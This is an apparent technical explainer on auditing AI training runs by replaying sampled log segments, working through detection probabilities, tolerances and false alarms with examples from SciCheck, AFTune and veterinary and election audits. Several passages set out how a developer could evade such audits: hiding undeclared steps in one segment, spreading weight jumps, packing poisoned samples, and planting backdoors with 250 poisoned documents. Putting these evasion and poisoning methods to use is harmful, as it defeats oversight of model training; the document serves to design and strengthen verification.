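The correction accounts only for fabrications that replay misses. APHIS assumes that a healthy animal never tests positive, and the one-failure rule is likewise valid only if an honest segment never fails.

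### Fixed numbers, fixed shares and fixed samples

A longer log needs a larger sample if the number of fabricated segments, rather than their share of the log, stays the same. The swapped bound depends only on the number of fabricated segments, K, and the share of the log that the verifier replays, n/N. To catch at least one of five fabricated segments with 95% probability, a verifier must replay about 45% of the log, whether it has 2,500 segments or 25,000. APHIS describes the same effect in herds. With a test that detects 86% of cases, finding at least one of ten infected animals takes 59 tests in a herd of 200 and 300 tests in a herd of 1,000, or about 30% of the animals in each herd.

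This affects how a regulator should write its rules. Some US states have required officials to recount a fixed share of precincts, such as 1%. Aslam and colleagues object that such a rule can require too much work in some elections and too little in others. By the rule of three, a 1% sample gives 95% confidence of finding a bad precinct only if at least 300 are bad. In a log of 2,500 segments, a 1% rule would mean 25 replays, and if five segments were fabricated, the verifier would catch the developer only about 5% of the time.

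Because K and n are interchangeable, a verifier with a fixed budget can use the same table to find how much fabrication its sample would catch. Catching a log with 50 fabricated segments takes 144 replays, so 50 replays will catch a log with 144 fabricated segments with 95% probability. Berghoff's verifier, which replays 50 segments, can therefore expect to catch a log that is at least 5.8% fabricated. In a log of a million segments, the square-root rule would give 1,000 replays, enough to catch a fabricated fraction of about 0.3%.

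Martin and colleagues use the swapped formula to interpret a clean result. If a vet tests 20 hens from a flock of 5,000 and finds no infection, up to 694 birds could still be infected, at 95% confidence. After 200 clean tests, the limit falls to 73.

### One segment can hide many more steps than it declares

The calculations count segments, but the harm depends on what happened inside them. Berghoff points out that an attacker who fabricates only a few segments can use only a little poisoned data, which may make the attack too weak to work. But the attacker can also lie about how many steps a segment took, training on a large amount of poisoned data for far longer than the log declares. The verifier can't confirm the declared number of steps without replaying that segment.

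Suppose each of the 2,500 segments declares 100 steps, for a total of 250,000. The verifier wants to catch false training of 25,000 steps or more, equivalent to 10% of the run. It assumes that these steps would fill 250 segments, so it replays 29 of the 2,500. The developer instead hides 25,000 undeclared steps in a single segment, which makes K 1 instead of 250. The chance of catching it is 29/2,500, or 1.2%, instead of 95%. Getting back to 95% would take 2,375 replays.

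Election auditors face a milder form of this problem. Aslam and colleagues use a rule which assumes that an attacker would switch at most 20% of the votes in any precinct, since a larger shift would look suspicious. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two, so each corrupted precinct can change the margin by at most 40% of its votes. If the winner leads by 1% in a county with 400 equal precincts, an attacker must have corrupted at least ten to change the result. Officials can then set K = 10 and recount 103 precincts for 95% confidence. A precinct's known number of voters also limits the damage that one corrupted count can do, but the declared number of steps in a training segment doesn't limit the damage that fabricating it can do.

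Berghoff considers favouring segments in which the weights or the model's performance change much more than usual, since a segment with thousands of hidden steps might stand out. An attacker can alter the recorded weights at neighbouring checkpoints to split one big jump into several ordinary-looking ones. If this hides the jump, the sample is no better than a uniform one, and the hypergeometric formula applies again with K equal to the number of segments altered.

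The check may still be worth having, because spreading the jump creates more fabricated segments. Suppose the hidden training moves the weights 20 times as far as an average segment does, and the verifier replays every segment that moves them more than twice as far as average. The attacker then has to spread the jump over at least ten segments to stay under that limit, which raises the detection probability with 50 random replays from 2% to about 18%. But poisoned training need not move the weights that far from their starting point, even over many steps, and in that case the attacker has no large jump to spread.

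A verifier that uses such warning signs should add the suspicious segments to a uniform random sample instead of replacing part of it. The random sample then keeps its calculated detection probability even if the attacker has learned to avoid suspicion. The random sample must still be large enough for the smallest K that could do serious harm, which is 1 if the verifier can't limit the number of hidden steps.

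## A test on fabricated runs: ten replayed segments each

The formulas so far come from counting samples, but in a working audit, replay might miss fabricated segments, or the draws might be less random than the verifier intended. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in SciCheck by fabricating parts of training runs, replaying ten segments of each run and counting how many runs passed.

### How the test worked

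The test used training runs of three kinds of small neural network. One separates signals from background in physics data, one classifies pictures as cats or dogs, and one compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits. Each kind came in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters.

In a fabricated run, the simulated developer trained honestly for the first 90, 70 or 50% of the steps and then stopped. For every skipped step, it committed its last genuine checkpoint again. It also had to report statistics for each step, so it copied them from its last genuine pass through the data and added a little noise.

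The test used 45 runs for each kind of network at each fabricated fraction, with five runs for every combination of three sizes and three random seeds. The verifier replayed ten different 50-step segments from each run.

A skipped segment always failed when the verifier drew it. Its recorded start and end are the same checkpoint, so the gap between replay and record equals the distance the replay moved. SciCheck's error is therefore exactly 1, which is above the loosest tolerance in the test, 0.84.

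SciCheck also compares the reported statistics with those from an honest run by the verifier. This check did little to catch fabrication because the developer had copied genuine statistics. Nguyen and colleagues tried three statistical detectors, and each ranked a random fabricated run as more suspicious than a random honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Two other attacks in the test, flipping the signs of some gradients and corrupting training data, altered every step. The verifier rejected all of these runs. When f = 1, replaying a single segment is enough to catch the attack, so only the fabricated runs test the sampling formula.

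### Predicted and measured pass rates

At most (1 − f)^10 of runs should pass, according to the binomial formula. The measured shares are close to that limit in most cases.

| Fabricated fraction | Should pass, at most | Physics network | Image classifier | Digit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 17 of 45 (38%) | 22 of 45 (49%) | 14 of 45 (31%) |
| 30% | 3% | 1 of 45 (2%) | 2 of 45 (4%) | 1 of 45 (2%) |
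| 50% | 0.1% | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

If the true pass rate is 35%, the standard error with 45 runs is about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily produce measured rates of 31% or 38%. The image classifier's 49% is harder to attribute to chance.

The bottom row is a weak test of the formula. With no passes in 45 runs, the rule of three only bounds the pass rate below about 7%. Pooling all 135 runs lowers the limit to about 2%, still far above the predicted 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,000 runs without a pass.

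### Why 22 image-classifier runs passed

The first step is to replace the binomial bound with the exact prediction for this log. The image classifier trained on 21,248 pictures in batches of 128, or 166 steps per pass through the data. Its 25 passes took 4,150 steps, or 83 segments.

A developer who stops after 90% of the steps has computed 3,735 of them. These fill 74 segments and the first 35 steps of the next one. The remaining eight segments are entirely skipped. The partly computed segment is fabricated too, because its recorded end doesn't follow from its start, so K is 9 and f is 10.8%. The hypergeometric formula gives

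$$P_{\text{miss}}=\binom{74}{10}\bigg/\binom{83}{10}\approx 0.295$$

This is the exact 30% that Nguyen and colleagues quote. With only the eight skipped segments counted as fabricated, it would be 34%.

The draws came from recorded random seeds, so the researchers could trace why each run passed. In 21 of the 22 runs that passed, the sample contained none of the nine fabricated segments. In the other run, the verifier drew the partly computed segment, but the replay did not expose it.

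So 21 of 45 samples missed, where the formula predicts about 13. If the samples are independent, the probability of 21 or more misses is

$$\sum_{j=21}^{45}\binom{45}{j}\,0.295^{\,j}\;0.705^{\,45-j}\approx 0.011$$

That is about one chance in 90. But there were three kinds of network, and the chance that at least one would show an excess this unlikely is about 3%. Across all three, 53 of the 135 runs with 10% fabricated passed, while the exact formula predicts about 44. An excess that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

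The tracing shows that a loose tolerance accounts for only one of the passes, but it doesn't explain why so many samples missed. That may have been luck, or some runs may have shared their draws, for example because networks of different sizes used the same seed. If each sample had been used for three runs, the 45 runs would have had only 15 independent samples. The chance that at least seven of those 15 would miss is about 12%, so the result would not be surprising.

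A verifier can test this without training anything by running its sampling program a million times on a list of 83 segments, nine of them marked, and counting how often the sample misses all nine. If the miss rate is close to 29.5% and each training run gets its own sample, the excess was luck.

### How many segments this short log needs

Nguyen and colleagues recommend replaying 29 segments for a 95% chance of detection. This number comes from the binomial formula, which doesn't account for the length of the log, so it is higher than necessary for the image classifier.

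There are two reasons. The partly computed segment raises the fabricated fraction from 10% to 10.8%, which alone lowers the binomial answer to 27. Drawing without replacement from only 83 segments lowers it further:

| Different segments replayed | Miss probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| 22 | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 23 | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| 27 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 29 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

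The verifier needs 23 segments. The veterinary shortcut gives the same answer, since (1 − 0.05^(1/9)) × 79 is 22.4, which rounds up to 23.

Those 23 segments still make up 28% of the run. The physics network trained for about 33,200 steps, or 664 segments, so even 29 replays would cover only 4.4% of its run.

The figure of 23 also depends on the partly computed segment failing its replay. A verifier that can't rely on this should count only the eight segments that certainly fail (K = 8), which means replaying 25 segments.

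### When a fabricated segment passes its replay

The partly computed segment that passed had an error of 0.58, below the verifier's tolerance of 0.65. That error may seem high, since only 15 of the 50 steps were missing. If every step moved the weights equally far in the same direction, the error would be 0.30.

But training doesn't move in a straight line. If the steps went in unrelated directions, the distance covered would grow with the square root of their number, and the missing 15 steps would give an error of about √(15/50), or 0.55, which is close to the measured value. By the same rough model, a verifier needs a tolerance below √(5/50), or about 0.32, to catch a segment missing only its last five steps.

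To include such failures in the formula, let b be the probability that a fabricated segment fails when the verifier replays it. (The veterinary formula in the previous section called this s.) One draw can come up clean in two ways. The segment is genuine, with probability 1 − f, or it is fabricated and passes anyway, with probability f(1 − b). These add up to 1 − fb, so n independent draws give

$$P_{\text{miss}}=(1-fb)^n$$

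With b = 1, this is the binomial formula. A lower b has the same effect as a smaller fabricated fraction.

If a fraction f = 0.1 of a long log is fabricated and replay exposes a fraction b = 0.8 of the fabricated segments it reaches, each replay has a probability fb = 0.08 of exposing fabrication. With 29 replays, the miss probability is 0.92^29, or 8.9%, compared with 4.7% for perfect replay. To restore 95% detection, the verifier needs ln 0.05/ln 0.92 = 35.9, or 36 replays. As a rule of thumb, the required sample size is the sample size for perfect replay divided by b.

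*Prevalence of Mycobacterium avium in Slaughter Pigs* uses the same multiplication to calculate how often 36 blood samples would reveal an infected herd.

### When more replays don't help

The formula treats each fabricated segment's chance of passing as independent of the others. But the verifier normally applies the same tolerance to every segment, so if one fake passes, others of the same kind probably will too.

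Suppose that four out of five verifiers set a tolerance that catches every fabricated segment, and the fifth sets one so loose that it catches none. On average, b is again 0.8. But with 29 replays, the average miss probability is now

$$0.8\times 0.9^{29}+0.2\approx 0.238$$

That is 24%, compared with 8.9% when each fake passes or fails independently. The second term doesn't contain n, so the average never falls below 20%, however many segments the verifiers replay. The verifier with the loose tolerance gets a clean result every time, so it can't tell from its own audit that something is wrong.

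Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, ran into this limit with a different kind of computation, a chain of steps that included a language model's answers to questions. These answers vary from run to run, so the verifier reran the answering step several times and accepted the recorded answer if the median difference was within a tolerance.

The tolerance accepted 44 of 45 honest reruns and rejected 104 of 105 answers that belonged to a different question. But when the recorder fabricated an answer to the right question, the tolerance accepted it in 27 of 29 trials, even with five reruns. More reruns measure the difference more precisely, but they don't move it outside the tolerance.

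Alimoğlu also tried setting a separate tolerance for each execution, based on how much its reruns varied. This caught 19 of the 29 fabrications and, with five reruns, rejected no honest answers. The best single tolerance that also rejected no honest answers caught nine.

A verifier should therefore test its tolerance on deliberately fabricated segments before it decides how many training segments to replay. The test should include partly computed segments, because these are harder to catch than segments in which the weights never change.

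### False alarms grow with the sample

The earlier false-alarm figures come from a simple formula. If an honest segment fails with probability a, and failures are independent, the chance that an honest log fails at least once is

$$P_{\text{false alarm}}=1-(1-a)^n$$

This is the detection formula with a in place of f. Under the one-failure rule, an honest log with a 1% false-alarm rate per segment fails as often as a log that is 1% fabricated and replayed without error. A verifier that replays 299 segments to catch the fabricated log 95% of the time would also reject the honest log 95% of the time.

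| False-alarm rate per segment | 10 replays | 29 replays | 299 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 26% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 25% | 95% |

Cattle testing has the same problem. *Towards Risk-Based Test Protocols* examines tuberculosis tests in British herds, using an official estimate that 99.9% of healthy cows test negative. At that rate, the chance of exactly one false positive rises from about one in 20 for a herd of 50 to one in three for a herd of 600. A herd can also have more than one, so the chance of at least one false positive in a healthy herd of 600 is about 45%. If only 99.67% of healthy cows test negative, that chance rises to 86%.

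In SciCheck, replay wrongly rejected about 3% of the honest image-classifier runs, or roughly four of 135. With ten replays per run, that would be a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% per segment. At that rate, 29 replays per run would wrongly reject about 8% of honest runs. This projection assumes that segments fail independently, which the experiment gives good reason to doubt.

### Why false alarms from one tolerance come together

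SciCheck's verifier replays segments of its own honest run and sets its tolerance to ten times the largest error, with a small minimum in case that error is close to zero. For the image classifier, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. The largest honest errors must therefore have ranged from about 0.005 to 0.084, a 17-fold difference between verifiers that followed the same procedure.

The tolerance depends on how accurately the verifier's own run happens to replay. A very accurate replay gives a tight tolerance, which may lead the verifier to reject honest developers, while a less accurate one gives a loose tolerance, which may let a partly computed segment through. Both errors occurred in the test.

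Nguyen and colleagues traced the false alarms to the verifier through two control experiments. They retrained the developers' 300,000-parameter networks from the same seeds and checked them with a new verifier run. Replay had wrongly rejected three honest image-classifier runs of this size in the original experiment, but it rejected none in the controls.

Suppose one verifier in 20 sets its tolerance so tight that 20% of honest segments fail, and the other 19 never raise a false alarm. The average false-alarm rate is then 1% per segment.

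| Replays | Honest logs rejected, if failures are independent | Honest logs rejected, if one verifier in 20 causes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| 29 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 95% | 5.0% |

On average, the shared tolerance rejects fewer honest logs than independent errors would, because the share rejected can't rise above 5%. But all of these rejections fall on developers who face the badly set verifier, which rejects 89% of them after ten replays and nearly all of them after 29. If a rejected developer asks for another audit with the same tolerance, the result will almost certainly be the same.

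Shared errors also make it harder to measure the false-alarm rate. Surveys face this problem when they sample in groups. As Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains, animals from one herd resemble one another, so each additional animal from that herd adds less information than one from elsewhere. The sample must be larger by a factor called the design effect:

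$$D=1+(g-1)\rho$$

Here g is the number of animals sampled from each herd, and ρ is the share of total variation that comes from differences between herds. If the herds don't differ, ρ is 0 and the sample needs no correction. If all animals in a herd are identical, ρ is 1 and a herd counts as a single animal. In Stevenson's example, a survey about cooking stoves visits 75 households in each village. With ρ = 0.2, D is 15.8, so the survey needs almost 16 times as many households as one that picks them individually.

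Replays are grouped by the verifier's tolerance, as animals are grouped by herd. In the invented example, the variance between verifiers is 0.05 × 0.2² − 0.01² = 0.0019 and the total variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so ρ is 0.19. With 100 honest replays under each tolerance, D is 20. Those 100 replays therefore give as much information about the average false-alarm rate as five replays, each by a different verifier.

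Alimoğlu makes this correction for the language-model answers. With one error in 45 honest comparisons, the uncorrected false-alarm rate would be 2.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 11.6%. But the 45 comparisons came from 15 questions, each answered three times. Counting by question gives one error in 15, or 6.7%, with an interval of 1.2 to 29.8%.

### Checking a failure before rejecting the log

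The formula for false alarms assumes that the verifier flags a run after one failed replay. It could instead require two failures. In the pig study, the monitoring system counts a herd as infected only if at least two of 36 samples are positive.

This rule reduces false alarms but requires more replays. To miss under it, the verifier must find either no failures or exactly one. With perfect replay, the miss probability is

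$$(1-f)^n+nf(1-f)^{n-1}$$

If 10% of a long log is fabricated, 29 replays have only an 80% chance of detecting it under this rule, and the verifier needs 46 to reach 95%. But if each honest segment has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this rule with 46 replays would reject about 8% of honest logs, compared with 25% for the one-failure rule with 29 replays.

Requiring two failures has two weaknesses. A developer who fabricated only one segment would be safe, because there would be no second one to find. And if the false alarms come from a tolerance that is too tight, a second failure does little to confirm the first, so the badly set verifier in the invented example would still reject almost every honest log.

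A better approach is to investigate the first failure by other means. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that surveys of rare diseases usually treat false positives as impossible because vets follow up every positive result until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. They warn that this assumption may not hold when nobody runs a confirmatory test.

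For training, the second test has to differ from the first. The verifier could repeat the replay on the original type of chip and software and require an exact match, as Xia and colleagues do. This needs no tolerance, but it only works if the developer trained with deterministic settings. Otherwise, the verifier could set a new tolerance from honest replays on several machines. The verifier should fix this procedure before the audit, so that neither side can choose the second test to get the result it wants.

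The follow-up test needs little extra compute because it covers only the segments that failed. It reduces false alarms without reducing the number of segments the verifier samples. But it can't catch a fabricated segment that passed the first test, so the verifier can set a fairly tight tolerance in the first test and use the second to clear honest segments that failed.

### What the experiment leaves open

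The models in the SciCheck test were tiny. The largest was about 1/14,000 the size of the smallest of the billion-parameter models on which Xia and colleagues tested exact replay. The sampling formula doesn't depend on model size, but b and a depend on how rounding errors build up during a segment, so the tolerances from these small networks are no guide to those a large model would need.

Setting the tolerance as this test did may also be impractical for large models. Verifying a run of the 300,000-parameter image classifier took 12.0 seconds, longer than the 7.0 seconds needed to retrain it. Replaying ten segments took only 0.88 seconds of that, but the verifier first trained a full reference model of its own and built its statistical check from it. For a large model, the verifier would have to set its tolerance from a small number of honest segments, and the differences between verifiers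 in this test suggest that a tolerance set from so few could be wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested only one way of fabricating a run, and it was easy to expose. Repeating the same checkpoint gives an error of 1 in every skipped segment, far above any sensible tolerance. The developer in the experiment did not try to pass replay and would have gained nothing from seeing the draws during training. The experiment also did not test tampering with just one segment, which ten replays would have caught only 1.5 to 12% of the time.

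A developer who designs the log to pass replay could make b much smaller. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that forged logs can pass some replay checks with less computation than honest training requires. They argue that nobody yet understands the rounding noise of training well enough to set a tolerance that provably excludes such forgeries. If a forged segment always passes, b is zero and the miss probability is 1, even if the verifier replays the whole log.

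## An audit of fine-tuning: how detection falls when few blocks are faked

Jin and colleagues built AFTune to let clients audit fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, when a cloud provider does it for them. They calculate how likely a sample is to catch different kinds of cheating, from skipping half of the training to altering a few weights at one step.

### Cutting the run by layer as well as by step

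A neural network passes data up through a stack of layers. During training, gradients travel back down the stack and determine how each layer's weights should change. AFTune divides the run by step, as an ordinary log does, and also by layer. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers over a few neighbouring steps, so the run forms a grid of blocks.

The client replays blocks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. On the hardware that Jin and colleagues used, it had 16 gigabytes of memory. One of their test models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, has about 8 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights would fill that memory, but a few layers at a time fit.

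To replay a block, the client starts from the recorded weights of the block's layers. At each step, it feeds in the recorded signals from the layer below and gradients from the layer above, recomputes what the layers should produce, and compares the results with the record. Neighbouring blocks share their boundaries, as neighbouring segments do, so all the other blocks can be genuine even if one result is falsified.

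Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. In the main test, the provider trained it on 2,048 samples in batches of 16, which took 128 steps. Each block covers four layers and eight steps, so the grid has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. Ordinary training took 62.8 seconds, and recording the blocks added 21%. Replaying one block in the protected environment took 48.2 seconds, so replaying all 128 one after another would take about an hour and 43 minutes. The client can run several replays at once, but it still has a good reason to replay only a sample of the blocks.

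### The fewest blocks that cheating can touch

For each kind of cheating, Jin and colleagues count the fewest blocks it must change and use that number as K. K varies widely in the grid of 128 blocks.

| Cheating | Fewest blocks touched | Example | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping steps | The skipped fraction of all blocks | 25% of the steps | 32 |
| Poisoning data | Poisoned samples ÷ samples per block, rounded up | 10% of the samples | 2 |
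| Swapping layers | Swapped layers ÷ layers per block, rounded up | All 32 layers at one step | 8 |
| Altering weights | Layers' worth of altered weights ÷ layers per block, rounded up | 10% of the weights at one step | 1 |

Skipping a step affects a whole column of blocks, because no layer has a genuine result for that step. The provider can also swap layers or alter weights at one step and train honestly afterwards, which can affect only a single column.

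Replay can detect poisoned data only in the input blocks, at the bottom of the grid. The client supplied the data and knows its hashes, so replaying an input block reveals that the provider trained on something else. The blocks above correctly process the poisoned signals recorded as their input, so they pass.

If the client replays 26 random blocks, about 20% of the grid, it will almost certainly catch the skipped steps. It has an 85% chance of catching the swapped layers, a 37% chance of catching the poisoned data and a 20% chance of catching the altered weights.

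The count of two blocks for poisoned data is based on the provider packing the poisoned samples together. A block covers eight batches, or 128 samples, so 205 poisoned samples fit into two input blocks. If the provider scattered them at random, they would almost certainly reach all 16 input blocks, and the same 26 replays would catch them about 98% of the time. A client that doesn't know how the provider would arrange the samples has to plan for only two poisoned blocks.

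### Checking the published detection rates

Jin and colleagues use the hypergeometric formula. In one of their examples, the provider has fabricated 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client replays ten. The miss probability is

$$\frac{900}{1000}\cdot\frac{899}{999}\cdots\frac{891}{991}\approx 0.347$$

so the client catches the provider 65.3% of the time. The binomial formula gives 65.1%. The swapped bound gives 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4%, and the exponential approximation 1 − e^(−nK/N) gives 63.2%. All of these are good enough for planning an audit.

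The approximations can be far off when K is small and the sample is large. If the provider has fabricated one block in 1,000 and the client replays 950, the true detection probability is 95%, but the binomial and exponential formulas both give about 61%.

Jin and colleagues also publish detection rates for Llama-3.1-8B under fourteen combinations of cheating, block size and sample size. The table below compares these rates with the values the hypergeometric formula gives for 32 layers, 128 steps and sample sizes rounded up.

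| Cheating | Layers × steps per block | K | Blocks replayed | By the formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip 50% of steps | 4 × 8 | 64 | 7 of 128 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Skip 25% of steps | 4 × 8 | 32 | 7 of 128 | 87.4% | 87.3% |
| Poison 10% of data | 4 × 8 | 2 | 26 of 128 | 36.6% | 35.9% |
| Same, input blocks only | 4 × 8 | 2 | 2 of 16 | 24.2% | 97.8% |
| Poison 10% of data | 4 × 4 | 4 | 52 of 256 | 59.9% | 59.0% |
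| Same, input blocks only | 4 × 4 | 4 | 4 of 32 | 43.1% | 99.9% |
| Swap all layers | 4 × 8 | 8 | 26 of 128 | 84.7% | 87.3% |
| Swap all layers | 2 × 8 | 16 | 52 of 256 | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Swap 75% of layers | 4 × 8 | 6 | 26 of 128 | 75.2% | 79.6% |
| Swap 75% of layers | 2 × 8 | 12 | 52 of 256 | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Alter 20% of weights | 4 × 8 | 2 | 39 of 128 | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| Alter 20% of weights | 2 × 8 | 4 | 77 of 256 | 76.3% | 76.3% |
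| Alter 10% of weights | 4 × 8 | 1 | 64 of 128 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Alter 10% of weights | 2 × 8 | 2 | 128 of 256 | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Ten of the fourteen rows can be reproduced this way to within about one percentage point. Of the other four, the published rates for swapping all or 75% of the layers, with four layers per block, are too high by 2.6 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. The two rows for input blocks only are much further off.

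The input-only rows list a sampling rate of 10%. Ten percent of the 16 input blocks rounds up to two replays, which catch the poisoning 24% of the time. The published 97.8% makes sense only if the 10% refers to the whole grid. The client then replays 13 of the 16 input blocks and catches the poisoning 97.5% of the time. A client that took the 10% to mean input blocks would badly overestimate its chance of catching the poisoning.

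A slightly different grid, with 34 layers and 136 steps, reproduces all fourteen published figures to the last digit when the 10% is taken from the whole grid and each sample size is rounded to the nearest whole number. The two extra layers could be the embedding, which turns words into numbers before the first layer, and the output stage. Another of Jin and colleagues' tests supports this, because it places layers 7 to 10 in the fifth and sixth two-layer blocks, where they would fall if layer numbering starts at zero and an embedding comes first. The 136 steps are harder to explain, because 2,048 samples in batches of 16 make 128 steps.

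This reconstruction would also explain the rates for swapped layers. Dividing 34 layers into groups of four gives 8.5 groups. The calculation matches the published figures only if it uses eight groups for the grid size and nine for the number of swapped blocks, so it swaps more blocks than the column contains.

### With one fabricated segment, detection is the share replayed

The row for altering 10% of the weights with four-layer blocks is the simplest in the table. The provider has changed one block, the client replays half the grid, and the detection probability is 50%. With K = 1, the hypergeometric formula has a single factor when written in its swapped form:

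$$P_{\text{miss}}=\frac{N-n}{N},\qquad P_{\text{detect}}=\frac{n}{N}$$

In an ordinary log, a uniform sample is also equally likely to include any segment. If only one segment is fabricated, the chance of sampling it is therefore the share of the log the sample covers, and a verifier that wants 95% detection must replay 95% of the segments.

For a larger K that is still small compared with N, the swapped bound gives the share needed for 95% detection:

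$$\frac{n}{N}\approx 1-0.05^{1/K}$$

| Fabricated segments (K) | Share to replay for 95% detection | Replays for 95% in a log of 10,000 | Detection with 300 replays in that log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 78% | 7,764 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 45% | 4,507 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 2,588 | 26% |
| 22 | 13% | 1,272 | 49% |
| 50 | 6% | 581 | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 294 | 95% |

A sample of 300 gives good protection against 100 fabricated segments but very little against five. At the top of the table, the probability of detection is almost proportional to K, so a developer who halves the number of fabricated segments roughly halves its risk of being caught.

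Nguyen and colleagues give a 1.5 to 12% chance of catching a single altered segment with ten replays. The chance varies only because their runs differ in length. Ten segments are 12% of the image classifier's log, about 5% of the digit network's and 1.5% of the physics network's. If the image classifier had trained for ten times as many steps, ten replays would have had only a 1.2% chance of catching a single altered segment.

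By contrast, when 10% of a run is fabricated, SciCheck's 29 replays are enough for a log of any length. The next table shows the replays needed for 95% detection when the fabrication is a fixed share of the log and when it is a fixed number of segments.

| Segments in the log (N) | 1% fabricated | Five fabricated | One fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 450 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 4,507 | 9,500 |
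| 100,000 | 298 | 45,072 | 95,000 |

The 1% column levels off just below 299, the sample size given by the binomial formula. The other two keep growing in proportion to the length of the log. A claim such as "300 replays give 95% confidence" therefore means little unless the verifier also states what fabricated fraction it assumes.

Jin and colleagues tested two published methods for planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or topic. Both methods edit a model's weights directly. The edits covered four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which filled two blocks of two layers each. When the client replayed either block, the recorded result differed from the correct one by far more than rounding could explain. But a client that replays 10% of the grid at random has only a 19% chance of drawing at least one of the two blocks, and it would have to replay about 78% to raise that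 chance to 95%.

### 1,401 poisoned samples in 22 blocks

The client can do better if it knows where a certain kind of cheating must appear. Jin and colleagues assume four steps per block and 1,401 poisoned samples, the number used in an earlier backdoor experiment. With batches of 16, each input block covers 64 samples, so the poisoned samples fill at least 22 input blocks (1,401 / 64 ≈ 21.9).

If the client replays a random 10% of the input blocks in a long run, its detection probability is

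$$1-0.9^{22}\approx 90\%$$

Raising this to 95% would take about 13% of the input blocks, as in the row for K = 22 above.

In a model with eight layer-blocks, the input blocks make up one eighth of the grid, so a sample of 10% of them is only 1.25% of all blocks. If the client drew that many blocks from the whole grid instead, it would catch the poisoning about 24% of the time. But a client that replays only input blocks can't detect tampering in higher layers, and a provider that knew of this plan could tamper there without being caught.

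The calculation again assumes tight packing. If each of the 1,401 poisoned samples were in a different input block, the client would need to replay only about 0.2% of the input blocks for 95% detection, about one-sixtieth of what tight packing requires.

### 250 poisoned documents

When a model is trained from scratch, poisoned documents can make up an even smaller share of the log. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into their training data. With 250 poisoned documents, every model acquired a backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a certain phrase, but 100 were not enough for the backdoor to work.

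The larger models needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller ones, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues considered outsiders who slip poisoned documents into a developer's data. Replay can help only if the developer knows about the documents and conceals them, for example by listing harmless ones in their place. Every segment that used a poisoned document is then fabricated.

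Souly and colleagues spread the documents through the training data at random. Suppose that a developer conceals documents spread in this way, and the verifier replays 1% of the segments. Each document has a 99% chance of being outside the sample, whatever the positions of the others, so the chance that all 250 are outside is

$$0.99^{250}\approx 0.081$$

The detection probability is 92% regardless of the number of segments, even if some segments contain several of the documents.

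A developer that controls its own training can choose where the poisoned documents go. If it puts all 250 into one segment, K is 1 and a 1% sample catches that segment 1% of the time. In a log of 10,000 segments for the 13-billion-parameter model, each segment covers 26 million tokens, so the documents would take up only 1.6% of one segment.

| Segments containing poisoned documents | Detection when replaying 1% of the log | Share to replay for 95% detection |
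|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 1% | 95% |

The bottom rows may understate how many documents a developer would need, since Souly and colleagues found in smaller tests that models need more documents when each batch contains many of them. The verifier can't rely on this, though, because even 2,500 documents would fit into one of the 26-million-token segments.

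The number of documents stays roughly constant as models grow, so a verifier with a fixed replay budget becomes less likely to catch them. For the 600-million-parameter model, replaying 120 million tokens covers 1% of the run and gives a 92% chance of catching 250 scattered documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the same 120 million tokens cover only 0.046% of the run, and the chance falls to 11%. To keep it at 92%, the verifier must replay 2.6 billion tokens.

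These figures hold only if one concealed document is enough to make a segment fail. In a segment of 26 million tokens, a document of average length makes up 0.0065% of the data, and replacing it might change the recorded weights by less than a verifier's tolerance. A bit-for-bit comparison would almost certainly detect the change. A verifier that uses a tolerance should test it on a segment with one substituted document. If that segment passes, scattering the documents would make them harder to detect, which is the opposite of the pattern in the table.

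### Shorter segments

As in the earlier comparison of 50-step and five-step segments, shorter segments reduce the replay needed to catch a continuous fabricated stretch, but not isolated fabricated steps. Suppose a developer fabricates a continuous stretch of 500 steps in a 50,000-step run. A developer who knows the segment boundaries can fit the whole stretch into one 500-step segment, but it would fill ten 50-step segments. The table gives the number of steps the verifier must replay for a 95% chance of detecting this stretch, and the number for a single altered step.

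| Steps per segment | Segments in the log (N) | Fabricated by the 500-step stretch (K) | Steps to replay for the stretch | Steps to replay for one altered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 1 | 47,500 | 47,500 |
| 100 | 500 | 5 | 22,500 | 47,500 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 10 | 12,900 | 47,500 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50 | 2,900 | 47,500 |
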